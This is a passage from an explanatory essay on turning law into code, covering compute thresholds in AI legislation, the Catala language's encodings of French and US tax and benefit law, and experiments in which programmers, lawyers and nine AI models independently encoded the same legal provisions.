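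The 1986 program's makers had already said that they were applying rules to individual cases and had not tried to simulate legal reasoning as a whole. They chose the Act partly because it had no case law yet. Gordon reports that Richard Susskind, a defender of legal expert systems, replied in 1987 that Leith had confused clear rules with clear cases. A rule can be unclear in some cases and still settle most of the cases that come up.

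Robert Kowalski, who led the Imperial College group behind the program, went further with Marek Sergot in *The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving* (1990). They argued that a program with one fixed interpretation can help with routine administration, but that vague or ambiguous law needs programs containing several, possibly conflicting, interpretations. They thought such programs would also be better for testing proposed legislation and advising citizens. Morris (2020), in *Spreadsheets for Legal Reasoning*, also answers the critics by treating code as one interpretation of the law rather than its correct meaning. These replies preserve the technique, but much of Leith's argument still holds, because a person has to choose the interpretations and the program's answer has no more authority than that choice.

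Gordon took a position between the two camps. He agreed with Leith that courts sometimes rewrite a rule while deciding a case, rather than only adding detail to it. But he kept the idea of a clear case, redefining it as one in which every known interpretation of the law leads to the same result. A later ruling can make a clear case hard by introducing a new interpretation, or it can make a hard case clear.

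A program can run Gordon's test. Under the state AI laws, a model is a hard case if it exceeds 10^26 operations only when the compute used to generate synthetic data is counted, because the two readings of the statutes disagree. If training alone took 1.5 × 10^26 operations, the case is clear and can be decided without resolving the ambiguity, because the model exceeds the threshold on either reading.

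Leith regards the decline of legal expert systems after the 1980s as proof that he was right. He quotes Kowalski's 2001 admission that logic programming had not lived up to its most ambitious promises. But Kowalski was explaining why programmers preferred languages such as Java, which has little to do with statutes. Leith's observation that many celebrated expert systems never reached ordinary users is better evidence. Tax software did reach them, and Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, calls it the field's clearest success. Its inputs are mostly numbers already recorded. Unlawful results still occur, mostly where people translate events into accounting categories, roughly where Leith would have expected them.

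### Vague words, intentions and hidden facts

The debate between Leith and the logic programmers was mainly about interpretation. Some terms in AI law are unevaluable for other reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason, who is checking, and when. A court that can question witnesses may be able to evaluate a term that a chip cannot, and a term that cannot be evaluated in May might be evaluable by September.

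An encoding needs truth values only for a rule's conditions, so we can set aside the old puzzle of whether logic can handle duties at all. As Wiles explains, the puzzle arises because a command such as "close the door" is neither true nor false. Wiles uses a formalism called input/output logic, in which a norm is a pair with conditions as the input and a duty as the output.

Vagueness is the reason closest to Hart's. The state laws count "material modifications" to a model, and a developer might use 10^22 operations to make a model more polite. Even if the developer handed over every log and every version of the model, a regulator might not know whether the change was material. More data would not help, because no one has decided what counts as material. A regulator can decide this by choosing a number, as the European Commission did with its 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models. The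 term then becomes easy to evaluate, but the number introduces some proxy errors.

Other terms refer to a state of mind. The California and New York laws use "intends to use", and the EU's recital on cumulative compute covers activities "intended to enhance" a model's capabilities. Suppose a model answers 10,000 mathematics questions. The compute counts if the engineers want examples for training, but not if they are evaluating the model's ability, although the chips perform the same operations in both cases. Courts often infer purpose from plans, budgets and emails, and a program can store the court's conclusion.

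The Nationality Act had a more manageable term of this kind, which let the Secretary of State extend a twelve-month limit to six years if he "thinks fit". Sergot and colleagues wrote one rule for ordinary cases and another that applied only if the minister had decided to extend the limit. This worked because the minister could settle the question by announcing his decision. A developer's account of its own intentions doesn't settle what they were, and the developer may have a reason to misstate them.

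Sometimes a term cannot be evaluated because the checker lacks access to a fact that somebody else knows. If a developer divides the training of one model among three cloud companies, each of which performs 4 × 10^25 operations, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, but no company's records show more than a third of it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that providers' records cover only their own machines, not those that developers own. Ansari adds that the EU, the US and the UK have relied on self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking that developers have disclosed every relevant run. Pooling the three companies' records would make this term evaluable, but it would not help with a vague term.

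### Text whose status depends on the future

A monitor with complete access and a precise definition may still be unable to evaluate a term yet, because the law makes a computation's status depend on a later event. Synthetic data is the main example in AI law.

Suppose a company is developing a new model in the EU, and 9 × 10^24 operations already count towards the model's training compute. In January, an older model generates 10 trillion tokens of worked solutions to mathematics problems, using 2 × 10^24 operations. While it generates them, the chips are doing inference.

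In March the company can delete the solutions, in which case the January work never counts and the total remains 9 × 10^24. If it instead trains the new model on them privately, the January work counts and the total rises to at least 1.1 × 10^25, which exceeds the EU threshold.

Two companies might have identical machines, data and records until the end of January. In March, one deletes its text and the other trains on it. The January work should therefore be classified as "not training compute" for the first company and "training compute" for the second. A monitor working in January receives the same information from both, so it must classify them the same way and will be wrong about one. A better sensor cannot help, because the companies do not yet differ in January.

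The European Commission's guidelines count computation that "will contribute" to a model's capabilities, so applying them requires predicting a decision that nobody has yet made. The monitor could use a written plan to make this prediction, which might often be correct, but the plan can change.

A program can handle this by keeping two totals. The lower total, here 9 × 10^24, includes only work that already counts, and the upper total, here 1.1 × 10^25, also includes work that might count later. If both totals are on the same side of the threshold, the program can answer. Here they are on opposite sides, so the answer is unknown until the company uses the text or deletes it. The program also needs a record linking each batch of text to the operations that produced it, for as long as any copy survives.

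Blocking code must also account for earlier work. When training on the solutions begins in March, the total jumps by 2 × 10^24 almost at once, because of work that finished in January, possibly in another building. A chip that counted only its own operations would not detect this jump. To stop the new training run in time, it would need the January record.

The delay is much shorter in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a model's attempts may be used in training within minutes or hours, so a monitor that waited a day could classify most of them. Legislators could also define the count so that the computation used to produce a text is added when training on that text begins. The count would then depend only on past events, but the regulator would learn of the computation later.

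Later events can also overturn an answer that was right when the program gave it. Under the Nationality Act, an abandoned newborn may be a citizen because nobody knows who the parents are. If someone later identifies them and neither parent qualified, the program has to withdraw its conclusion. Sergot and colleagues found no provision for this in the Act and thought its drafters had not anticipated it.

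### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some questions about programs have no general method for answering them, even if a checker can read every line of the code. Henry Gordon Rice published the best-known result of this kind in 1953. He proved that if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others do not, then no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

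A contrived example shows why no algorithm can always tell whether a program will train a large model. A program searches for whole numbers that solve some polynomial equation, trying every possibility in turn, and trains a large model only if it finds a solution. It therefore trains a model exactly when the equation has a solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can determine, for every such equation, whether a solution exists. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program will train a large model would do exactly that, which the proof rules out.

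Rice's theorem covers what a program computes, but training is a matter of how the program computes it. One program might train a model and another might copy the same parameters from a file. The equation example does not rely on this distinction, and it shows that the question "will this program train a model?" also has no general solution.

Software can easily recognise most training code, and the theorem allows a checker that is right about all of that code and returns "don't know" for the rest. The theorem also assumes that programs can run forever with unlimited memory. Anyone could find out whether a program will perform more than 10^26 operations in the next 90 days by running it for 90 days, though the check would use as much computation as the run.

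Engineers usually avoid such results by restricting which programs may run. A data centre could accept only jobs whose format states the model's size and the amount of training data in advance, so that a simple formula gives the total compute. It would then refuse some harmless programs that did not fit the format. Another option is to check a log after the run, when the contrived program has either trained a model or not, and the checker only has to read a finite record. The log must be complete and accurate, and even then it does not show what the company will do with the output next month. Hidden facts and future decisions are therefore more serious obstacles to checking compute thresholds than Rice's theorem.

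Even when an algorithm can answer a question, it may take too long. In *Business Process Regulatory Compliance Is Hard* (2015), Silvano Colombo Tosatto, Guido Governatori and Pierre Kelsen modelled an organisation's procedures as a flowchart of tasks, with duties that begin under certain conditions and end at deadlines. Deciding whether at least one route through the flowchart complies is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed route quickly, but no known method of finding a compliant route stays fast on all large problems. Deciding whether every route complies is coNP-complete, the corresponding difficulty for proving that no violation exists.

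The difficulty comes from the number of possible routes through a procedure, which exceeds a trillion (2^40) when there are 40 independent yes-or-no choices. These are worst cases, and software can often rule out large groups of routes together. A developer deciding whether to publish its synthetic data, merge in another model's weights and release in New York has only eight combinations to check. The result matters more for a company that wants to prove, before acting, that a large set of procedures can never break a large set of rules. Checking what happened afterwards is much easier because a log records only one route.

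### True, false and unknown

If a term has no answer yet, a program needs some way to represent that. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz proposed a third truth value in 1920 for statements about future events that nothing has settled. Programmers more often use a third value to mean "unknown", with simple rules for combining values. An "and" statement is false if any part is false, true if every part is true, and unknown otherwise. An "or" statement is true if any part is true, false if every part is false, and unknown otherwise. Negating unknown gives unknown.

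Here is a simplified rule based on New York's law, with an exception for university research:

```
D must report R
   if (R has used more than 10^26 operations
       or D intends R to use more than 10^26)
   and R trains a general-purpose model
   unless R is exempt university research
```

| Case | Used more than 10^26? | Intends to? | General-purpose? | Exempt? | Must D report? | Answer if unknown becomes false |
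|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large run, plans missing | True | Unknown | True | False | True | True |
| First day of a run | False | Unknown | True | False | Unknown | False |
| Large run, university's status unclear | True | Unknown | True | Unknown | Unknown | True |
| Small run for a narrow model | False | Unknown | False | Unknown | False | False |

In the first and last cases, the program can return a result despite the missing facts, because they could not change it. In the other two, turning "unknown" into "false" causes opposite errors. On the first day of a run, the program clears a developer that may already have a duty. When the university's status is unclear, the program assigns it a duty from which it may be exempt. Whether this default is cautious or lenient therefore depends on where the term appears in the rule.

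Ordinary software often makes the substitution without anyone noticing. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, has three truth values, but a search returns only the records for which its condition is true. If a regulator searches for runs above 10^26 operations, and then for runs at or below 10^26, a run with a blank compute field appears in neither list. Someone reading both lists could easily conclude that the run did not exist.

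Treating "unknown" as "false" is sometimes correct. Sergot and colleagues defended it for most exceptions because, if nobody can show that an exception covers someone, it is natural to assume that it does not. This suits laws that require whoever claims an exception to prove it. Likewise, a provider's duties under the EU's AI Act continue while it contests the presumption of high-impact capabilities, so a program should treat a pending rebuttal as unsuccessful. These defaults depend on who has to prove what, a legal question that the programmer should not settle by accident.

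An encoding can distinguish the three answers by using separate rules for when a term applies and when it does not. Bench-Capon and Visser call this a partial definition. For example, one rule might classify models that chat, write code and translate as general-purpose, and another might classify models that only transcribe speech as not general-purpose. If neither rule applies to a model, the program gives no answer.

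Three-valued logic can also return "unknown" when the known facts settle the answer. Suppose one rule requires a report if a run takes place in New York, and another requires the same report if it takes place elsewhere. If the location is unknown, each condition is unknown, and so is the combined answer, even though the developer must report in either case. A program can avoid this by trying every combination of values for the unknown facts and giving an answer if the result is always the same, much as Gordon's test tries every interpretation. Twenty independent yes-or-no unknowns produce about a million combinations, which is manageable for a rule this simple.

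What the program can do with a remaining "unknown" depends on its purpose. Software that advises can name the missing fact, and software that reports can send the question to a regulator. Software that controls chips must either let them run or stop them, so its designers have to decide in advance which it will do when the result is "unknown".

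## What building tax and benefit law in Catala showed

Exceptions such as New York's for university research also cause programmers difficulty because of where legislators put them. A statute usually states its general rule first and its exceptions later, sometimes many pages later. In most programming languages, special cases come first and a catch-all comes last. If a programmer rearranges the law to suit the language, lawyers will struggle to compare the code with the text, and it will be hard to tell which lines to change when the legislature amends a paragraph.

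Catala is a programming language that lets code follow the order of the statute it encodes. Researchers at Inria, France's national computer science institute, designed it with lawyers and have used it to encode part of the US tax code and two large French benefits. Most of the evidence about Catala comes from the people who built it, but they have published their code and many of its limits.

### Why statutes suit default logic

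Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko's *Catala* (2021) explains the language using section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code. People who sell their home pay no tax on the gain if they owned it and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. Later paragraphs cap the tax-free gain at $250,000, or $500,000 for some married couples, and exclude people who used the rule for another sale in the past two years.

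In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more facts come in. Section 121 works differently, because learning about last year's sale can make a tax-free gain taxable. Default logic allows for this. A default has the form

a : b / c

and permits the conclusion c if a is true and b is consistent with everything known. Here a is "the seller owned and lived in the home for long enough", b is "the seller has not used the rule in the past two years", and c is "the gain is tax-free". If the tax office discovers an earlier sale, b is no longer consistent with the facts and c lapses.

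Two defaults can also apply at once and give different results. A married couple may satisfy both the general rule, capped at $250,000, and the special rule, capped at $500,000. Prioritised default logic ranks the defaults so that the special rule applies. Sarah Lawsky, an American professor of tax law, formalised the underlying idea in *A Logic for Statutes*, and Merigoux and colleagues credit her with the argument that the prioritised version fits law best. Merigoux and colleagues found the pattern of rule and exception in every US and French statute they examined. They suspect that it is universal, but two legal systems are limited evidence for that.

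### How a Catala program works

A Catala file contains the statute itself, with the code for each paragraph directly below the legal text. In simplified form, the code for the two caps is:

```
# Paragraph (b)(1): the general cap
definition gain_cap equals $250,000

# Paragraph (b)(2)(A): certain married couples
exception definition gain_cap
  under condition paragraph_A_applies
  consequence equals $500,000
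```

Before writing such rules, the programmer lists the facts the rules need, which brings out questions the statute leaves implicit. Catala has no built-in length for a year, so the team had to find one, and a tax regulation sets it at 365 days. They also had to work out whether someone must own the home and live in it at the same time, and found that this isn't required.

Small errors are still easy to make. In the lecture *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code*, Merigoux (2022) sketched the same test in informal code that required more than two years, while the statute requires "2 years or more". Someone with exactly 730 days would lose the tax exemption under the sketch, but the actual Catala code implements the test correctly.

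In Catala, a definition can have several exceptions, and those can have exceptions of their own. Suppose a law gives developers 30 days to report a training run above 10^26 operations, but gives foreign developers 10 days and universities 60. The programmer writes the 30-day rule as the base, with the threshold as its condition, and attaches the 10-day and 60-day rules as exceptions.

| Developer | Operations | Exceptions that apply | Result |
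|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic company | 2 × 10^26 | None | The base rule gives 30 days |
| Foreign company | 2 × 10^26 | One | 10 days |
| Foreign university | 2 × 10^26 | Two | Conflict |
| Domestic company | 10^24 | None, and the base condition fails | No rule covers the case |
| Foreign company | 10^24 | One | 10 days |

The last result is wrong because the company has nothing to report. Catala evaluates the exceptions first and, if exactly one applies, does not evaluate the base rule's condition. A lawyer would assume that the 10-day limit applies only to runs above the threshold, but the programmer has to repeat the threshold in the exception.

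When two exceptions apply, the program stops and shows where both are. Merigoux and colleagues regard this as a sign of either a programming mistake or a flaw in the law. Stopping is safer than picking a deadline for the foreign university at random, but people only discover the clash when they run a case that triggers it. A program could pass all its tests for years before the first foreign university trained a large model and exposed the clash.

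If no rule makes a true-or-false condition true, Catala treats it as false, on the theory that this is how statutes work. A missing number or date, such as a blank compute field, has no such default, and the program halts when it needs one. A programmer who wants "unknown" as a possible answer to a condition has to represent it explicitly.

Catala also rejects definitions that depend on each other in a circle. Its developers had never encountered a circular reference in a statute. The European Commission's definition of training compute looks circular, and if a programmer encoded it naively, the program would contain a circular reference and the compiler would reject it.

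### Mistakes in software and in the law itself

| Law | Legal text | Size of the encoding | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| US section 121, about 15 percent of it | Up to paragraph (b)(4) | About 350 lines, including the law | Four two-hour sessions |
| French family benefits | 27 articles and various executive orders | About 1,500 lines, including the law | Not stated |
| French housing benefits | 106 pages | 7,000 lines of code | 170 hours |

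The section 121 sessions paired programmers with specialists in US tax law. Merigoux and colleagues concluded that a small team could encode the whole Internal Revenue Code in a few years. They based that estimate on eight hours' work on part of section 121, although a lawyer on the project had chosen the section as one of the hardest.

Family benefits are payments to French households based mainly on the number of children. The team's program agreed with the government's online simulator in every test they ran. The simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so the team read its source code, 365 lines of Python from the OpenFisca project. They found that the code applied the income cap to families with one child in France's overseas territories, although the law exempts them. OpenFisca corrected the code after the team reported the mistake.

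Merigoux and colleagues call this a bug in the "official implementation", which could be misleading because families use the simulator to estimate their benefits, while a separate system pays them. The bug is therefore not evidence that anyone received the wrong amount. It does show the limits of comparing outputs, since the two programs gave different results for a whole class of families and the tests missed it. The researchers found the error by reading the code, which was possible only because OpenFisca had published it.

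Housing benefits were a much larger project. *Règles, calcul et politique* (Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani, 2022) reports that these benefits go to more than 5.5 million recipients and cost about €18 billion a year. The family-benefits agency, CNAF, calculates them with two systems. One dates from about 1997 and is written in COBOL, an old business programming language, and the team found the published version unreadable. The other is proprietary and unpublished. Since the team could not inspect the existing code, they wrote their own from the law. A lawyer and a programmer worked together for 50 hours, and legal research and other programming took another 120.

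Translating the law into Catala revealed errors in the law itself. A ministerial order gave an amount as €459 when it should have been €59.47, and it left out a table of parameters. A programmer who followed the order faithfully would have used an amount nearly eight times the right one, and quietly fixing it would have made the code differ from the text. Only the ministry could correct the amount, and the government fixed both errors in an order of 29 July 2022.

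The team also looked at the forms that claimants fill in and found signs of programmers' decisions. One form asked for a child's date of conception, which is medical information, probably because it made the calculation easier. Another choice simplified people's family situation in a way that could confuse them. *Rules, Computation and Politics*, the article about the project, sorts these unnoticed choices into imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization". Because the researchers did not have the payment code, they had to infer most of these choices from the outside and could not say how many people were affected.

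Merigoux and colleagues also interviewed ten people in the ministries concerned. Engineers, not lawyers, write the rules for calculating housing benefits, and if CNAF says that it cannot implement a rule, the ministry rewrites it. Code can therefore influence the law as well as implement it. The researchers report that the ministries supervise CNAF's software but have neither access to the source code nor the expertise to check it. CNAF itself chooses the improvement targets that the ministries set for it. An encoding of the law written outside the agency gives a supervisor something to compare with the agency's answers.

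### Rebuilding the income-tax program

An earlier French project started from an existing program instead of the law. The tax directorate, DGFiP, calculates income tax with a system designed in 1990, which had about 80,000 lines in a private language called M and 6,000 lines of C to work around M's limitations. *Étude formelle de l'implémentation du code des impôts* gave M a precise mathematical meaning and tested it against data the directorate had published. Researchers could then use an automated solver to look for general properties of the tax, beyond the results for individual households.

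*A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* describes Mlang, a new open-source compiler. Its developers reconstructed how the old system worked, removed the need for the C workarounds and checked Mlang against the directorate's private tests. The directorate then began moving its production system to Mlang.

Passing those tests shows that Mlang computes the same tax as the old system, but not that either computes the tax the statute requires, because any misreading of the law in the original M code would carry over into Mlang. Catala's encoders started from the legal text to avoid this problem, but gave up the large set of known answers that made Mlang easy to test.

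### What the compiler proof covers

A compiler translates a program into another language so that other software can run it. Merigoux and colleagues proved that the step that turns Catala's defaults and exceptions into constructs common in other languages doesn't change the program's result. They checked the proof with F*, software that verifies mathematical proofs.

The proof covers about 100 lines of a 13,000-line compiler. It runs to roughly 3,500 lines and took a month of one person's time. While writing it, the team found that their first version of the theorem was false. The proof leaves out some features of the language, as well as the earlier steps that sort definitions and attach exceptions to their base rules. It also applies to a separate version of the translation step, which the team compared with the real compiler by eye. The documentation for version 1.1.0 of Catala still describes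 the certification as partial and the compiler as unstable.

Encoding the law correctly is a harder problem than compiling it correctly, and a complete proof of the compiler would not solve it, because even a perfect compiler would faithfully translate an encoding error. In *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*, Merigoux (2022) makes the programmer responsible for capturing the law's letter and intent, because computers cannot reason legally.

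Lawyers can check the programmer's work, and Catala's syntax is wordy largely to help them do so. In a small study, 18 French law students with no programming experience read the code for the start of section 121. It contained a deliberate mistake, in which one of "less than or equal to" and "greater than or equal to" had replaced the other. After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, but only two of the seven had spotted the mistake. Merigoux and colleagues find this very encouraging after a two-hour introduction, but five students were ready to certify a wrong encoding. Specialists in the relevant law would probably do better, but the study did not test any.

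### Who uses Catala

Catala had reached trials with the French state by 2026. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) mentions two completed proofs of concept, one with CNAF and one with the tax directorate. Neither amounts to using Catala to pay benefits or collect tax. The state still uses Mlang for income tax. *Mlang*, an entry in the government software catalogue code.gouv.fr, describes it as the compiler used to compute French taxpayers' bills.

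The tax directorate's project shows how an agency might organise the work. In its online tracker, DGFiP labels some tasks as needing legal interpretation. A programmer can mark a task as implemented, and separate labels show whether the directorate has validated the interpretation behind it.

The existing systems are a large obstacle to extending this work. Merigoux puts CNAF's benefits software at 6.9 million lines of COBOL and the unemployment agency's at 1.3 million lines of Java, and the law they implement changes every year.

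### Article 51 in Catala

A naive encoding of the EU's rule on models with systemic risk takes one line:

```
systemic_risk = cumulative_compute > 10^25
```

This ignores the provider's right to contest the presumption and the Commission's power to designate a model. In simplified Catala, with the legal text reduced to comments, a more faithful version is:

```
# Article 51(1): two ways into the class
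rule systemic_risk under condition
  high_impact or designated
  consequence fulfilled

# Article 51(1)(a): capabilities that someone has shown
label capabilities
definition high_impact equals capabilities_shown

# Article 51(2): the presumption
label presumption
exception capabilities
definition high_impact
  under condition cumulative_compute > 10^25
  consequence equals true

# Article 52: the Commission accepts the provider's arguments
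exception presumption
definition high_impact
  under condition rebuttal_accepted
  consequence equals false
```

The accepted rebuttal is an exception to the presumption, which is itself an exception to the need to show what the model can do. For models whose capabilities nobody has shown directly, the two encodings give these answers:

| Training compute | Rebuttal | Designated? | Naive answer | Faithful answer |
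|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 | None | No | Systemic risk | Systemic risk |
| 2 × 10^25 | Pending | No | Systemic risk | Systemic risk |
| 2 × 10^25 | Accepted | No | Systemic risk | No systemic risk |
| 8 × 10^24 | None | Yes | No systemic risk | Systemic risk |
| 2 × 10^25 | Accepted | Yes | Systemic risk | Systemic risk |

The naive program would keep imposing duties on the third model after the Commission had lifted them, and would miss the fourth. Catala handles the pending rebuttal correctly because it treats a condition as false unless it has been established.

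The designation belongs in the first rule, after "or". A programmer might instead make it a second exception to the presumption, next to the rebuttal. The program would then report a conflict that the Act does not contain, because for the last model one exception would evaluate to true and the other to false.

Even the faithful version depends on how the programmer reads the Act. Suppose the Commission accepts a rebuttal, and the provider then improves the model until tests show it matches the most advanced models. The code above still returns "no systemic risk", because it treats the accepted rebuttal as decisive until the Commission designates the model. On another reading, the rebuttal only cancels the presumption, and Article 51(1)(a) covers the model as soon as its capabilities are high enough. To encode that reading, the programmer would change "equals false" in the last rule to "equals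 capabilities_shown". The second reading seems closer to the Act's wording, but the compiler would translate both equally well.

### From tax law to AI law

Catala's structure of rules and exceptions carries over well to AI laws. So does the practice of keeping code beneath the legal text, since AI laws change quickly. If someone had encoded New York's law this way in December 2025, they could have gone straight from the March 2026 amendment to the definitions that needed new code. Having a lawyer and a programmer work through the text together should also help, because a pair encoding the state laws would soon have to ask whether generating synthetic data counts as training.

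A bigger difference is how the facts are established. A tax program mostly receives declared amounts, which the tax office can often check against figures from employers or banks. A developer's compute total usually has no second source, and the EU accepts estimates that are off by up to 30 percent. Classification under Article 51 also depends on a model's capabilities, which take testing and judgement to assess.

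Tax law has vague terms too. Someone with two homes may dispute which one is the "principal residence", and the section 121 program takes the answer as an input. Merigoux and colleagues deliberately limit Catala to areas such as tax and benefits, where applying the law generally doesn't require human judgement. Applying much of AI law usually does. For example, an encoding of California's definition of a foundation model would consist almost entirely of inputs that a person had already decided.

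AI law also offers little to test an encoding against. Mlang's developers could compare their results with the tax directorate's test cases, but compute thresholds cover few models, and regulators have not built up a comparable set of decided cases. An encoder would have to invent test cases and ask lawyers for the right answers.

The small number of models also changes the value of encoding the law. The 170 hours spent on housing benefits seem worthwhile for 5.5 million recipients, whose claims no office could calculate by hand. A regulator could apply Article 51 by hand to every model it covers, so the main benefit of encoding would be finding errors and ambiguities.

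## Experiments in which several people or models encode the same rule

Anyone who encodes Article 51 has few decided cases to test the code against. Another way to look for mistakes is to have several people or models encode the same text independently, then compare their programs. If the programs give different answers, either someone has made an encoding error or the law can be read in more than one way. Researchers have tried this with programmers, lawyers and, recently, AI models. Others have scored AI models against encodings that experts wrote.

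### Programmers and a speed limit

The University of Oxford's blog Practical Ethics points out that speeding is a strict liability offence, so the driver's reasons do not matter, and an algorithm seems to need only the car's speed and the limit. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti tested this with 52 programmers. They used a sensor to record a recent car's speed during an hour-long commute, and asked each programmer to write a program that would issue tickets from the data. Hartzog and Conti presented the results in a paper, *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, at Stanford in April 2013, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013).

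Some of the programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. All of them used the same speeds and limits, so measurement error cannot explain the difference.

An article on the experiment, *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), describes the choices the programmers faced. They could treat each reading above the limit as a separate offence or combine consecutive readings into one. They also had to decide whether a longer stretch of speeding was a more serious offence. Police officers with speed guns rarely have to think about this because they cannot track one car continuously.

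Suppose a sensor takes one reading per second and a driver spends three minutes at 2 mph over the limit. A program that counts each reading over the limit as a violation issues 180 tickets. A program that counts each continuous stretch of speeding as a violation issues one ticket, and a program that allows a margin of 5 mph, as many officers would, issues none.

The researchers also asked one group to apply the letter of the law and another to apply its intent, and gave a third a software specification that had been through legal review. The specification reduced the differences but did not eliminate them, and it reduced them only because its writers had already made some of the choices that the other groups had to make themselves. The experiment shows that programmers can get different results from the same rule even when it compares two exact numbers. It used one car, one commute and programmers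 without legal training, so it doesn't show how much real enforcement systems would differ.

### Lawyers and the Copyright Act

*Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) reports a two-week experiment in which legally trained participants separately encoded the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act 1968. The researchers then checked the code, both manually and with automated tools, against the rules of the programming language and a set of coding conventions. These checks made the encodings significantly more similar. *ICAIL 2021*, a commentary on an earlier presentation of the work, also reports this increase in similarity and stresses how much such encodings depend on a programming language that handles exceptions easily.

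Some disagreements remained because they came from the law itself. Witt and colleagues attribute them partly to ambiguous syntax. If a hypothetical Act covered "books, maps and charts printed in Australia", one coder might apply "printed in Australia" to all three and another only to charts. Other difficulties came from links between provisions of the Act, and between the Act and other texts. A coder who doesn't follow a cross-reference may miss a definition that changes the rule. Resolving these problems took legal judgement, which checks on the form of the code could not replace.

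The increase in similarity is hard to interpret because conventions can lead two people to write similar programs even when they interpret the law differently. If both name a variable `copy_is_infringing` and arrange their exceptions in the same order, their programs will look more similar even if one has misunderstood the main exception. A record of each coder's reasons would help a reviewer notice the misunderstanding. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) observe in *Explainability by design* that every translation from text to rules contains an implicit explanation of the text, and they propose a method for translating it into rules.

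### Finding every case on which two encodings disagree

Comparing the wording of two programs can mislead in either direction. "On or before 30 April" and "before 1 May" look different and mean the same, while swapping one "and" for an "or" barely changes the text and can reverse the result. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, compare encodings by their answers instead. They illustrate the method with an invented rule on keeping personal data, which in slightly shortened form reads:

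1. An organisation may retain personal data where a legal basis exists and no ground for deletion applies.
2. The data has to be deleted if (a) the retention period has expired; (b) the person has requested erasure.

The drafter left out the word between (a) and (b). One encoder supplies "or" and the other "and":

```
Encoding A:  may_keep = basis and not (expired or requested)
Encoding B:  may_keep = basis and not (expired and requested)
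```

| Legal basis? | Period expired? | Erasure requested? | A: may keep? | B: may keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| No | Either | Either | No | No |

The encodings disagree when there is a legal basis and exactly one of the two grounds applies. Vernie and Grabmair illustrate the second row with a scenario. A hospital has a legal basis for holding a patient's treatment records, the retention period expired last month, and the patient has not asked for erasure. Encoding A requires the hospital to delete the records, while encoding B lets it keep them. A lawyer with no programming experience can say which answer is right, or that the rule needs redrafting.

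The whole table is easy to write out for three facts but would be unmanageable for longer rules, so Vernie and Grabmair use a solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. The formula is "A and B give different answers". Each time the solver finds such a case, the method removes every fact that the disagreement does not depend on, which leaves a minimal pattern. It then excludes that pattern and searches again. When the solver proves that nothing else satisfies the formula, the patterns found so far cover every disagreement. The example has two patterns, one for each row in which the answers differ.

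### Nine models, ten provisions

Vernie and Grabmair applied the method to encodings by nine AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and six open-weight models. Each model encoded ten EU provisions, on subjects including data protection, consumer contracts, state aid and prohibited uses of AI. Each encoding was a tree of conditions, joined by "and", "or" and their negations, that led to one yes-or-no result, such as whether a contract term is unfair. The models received the text of the provision but not the recitals, guidelines or court rulings that a lawyer would normally consult.

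Two models rarely use the same words or level of detail, so comparing their encodings first requires a common set of facts. Vernie and Grabmair used Claude Opus 4.6 to match conditions that expressed the same legal concept in different encodings. They chose it because its matches were the most consistent over repeated runs, but consistent matches can still be wrong, and no benchmark existed for checking them. They then compared the trees down to the deepest conditions that both encodings shared, and ignored anything below them.

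The 90 encodings formed 360 pairs. Vernie and Grabmair set aside 56 of these because the two encodings had so little in common that they could hardly disagree. About half of the other 304 pairs were logically equivalent, and the rest gave different answers in at least one case. A single pair had as many as 58,283 minimal patterns. Encodings that shared more of their structure did not disagree noticeably less. The rank correlation between shared structure and disagreement was 0.09.

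Gemini's encodings differed from the other model's in 71 percent of its pairwise comparisons, while the figure for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 was 32 percent. Qwen's lower rate does not show that it encodes rules more accurately, because if only one model encoded a provision correctly, its encoding would differ from all eight others.

One pair of encodings can produce tens of thousands of patterns, too many to review, but most are variations on a few underlying disagreements. Vernie and Grabmair grouped the patterns by where in the tree the answers first differed and took the simplest from each group. This left 148 cases across all ten provisions, and Claude wrote each as a short story ending with a question.

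### An even split over race and policing

One of these cases concerns Article 5 of the AI Act, which prohibits AI systems that use biometric data, such as the geometry of a face, to categorise individuals by race, political opinions or several other characteristics. The prohibition does not cover "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement".

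In the story, a company sells police forces a system that infers people's race from their faces. The police do not use it to label or filter lawfully acquired datasets. The system is prohibited under the encodings by Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3, but not under those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5. The ninth model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had structured its encoding so that the question did not arise.

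The encodings differ in how they combine the conditions in the exception. Gemini's lifts the prohibition if any condition holds, while Claude's lifts it only if all of them hold. The four models that would allow the system treat law enforcement as an exception on its own. The other four also require the data to have been lawfully acquired.

People also disagree about how to read the clause. Vernie and Grabmair note that the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices treat law enforcement as one example within a single exception, while civil-society groups such as AlgorithmWatch have argued for a narrower reading. Compliance software built on one encoding would approve a product that software built on another would ban, and neither program would appear faulty.

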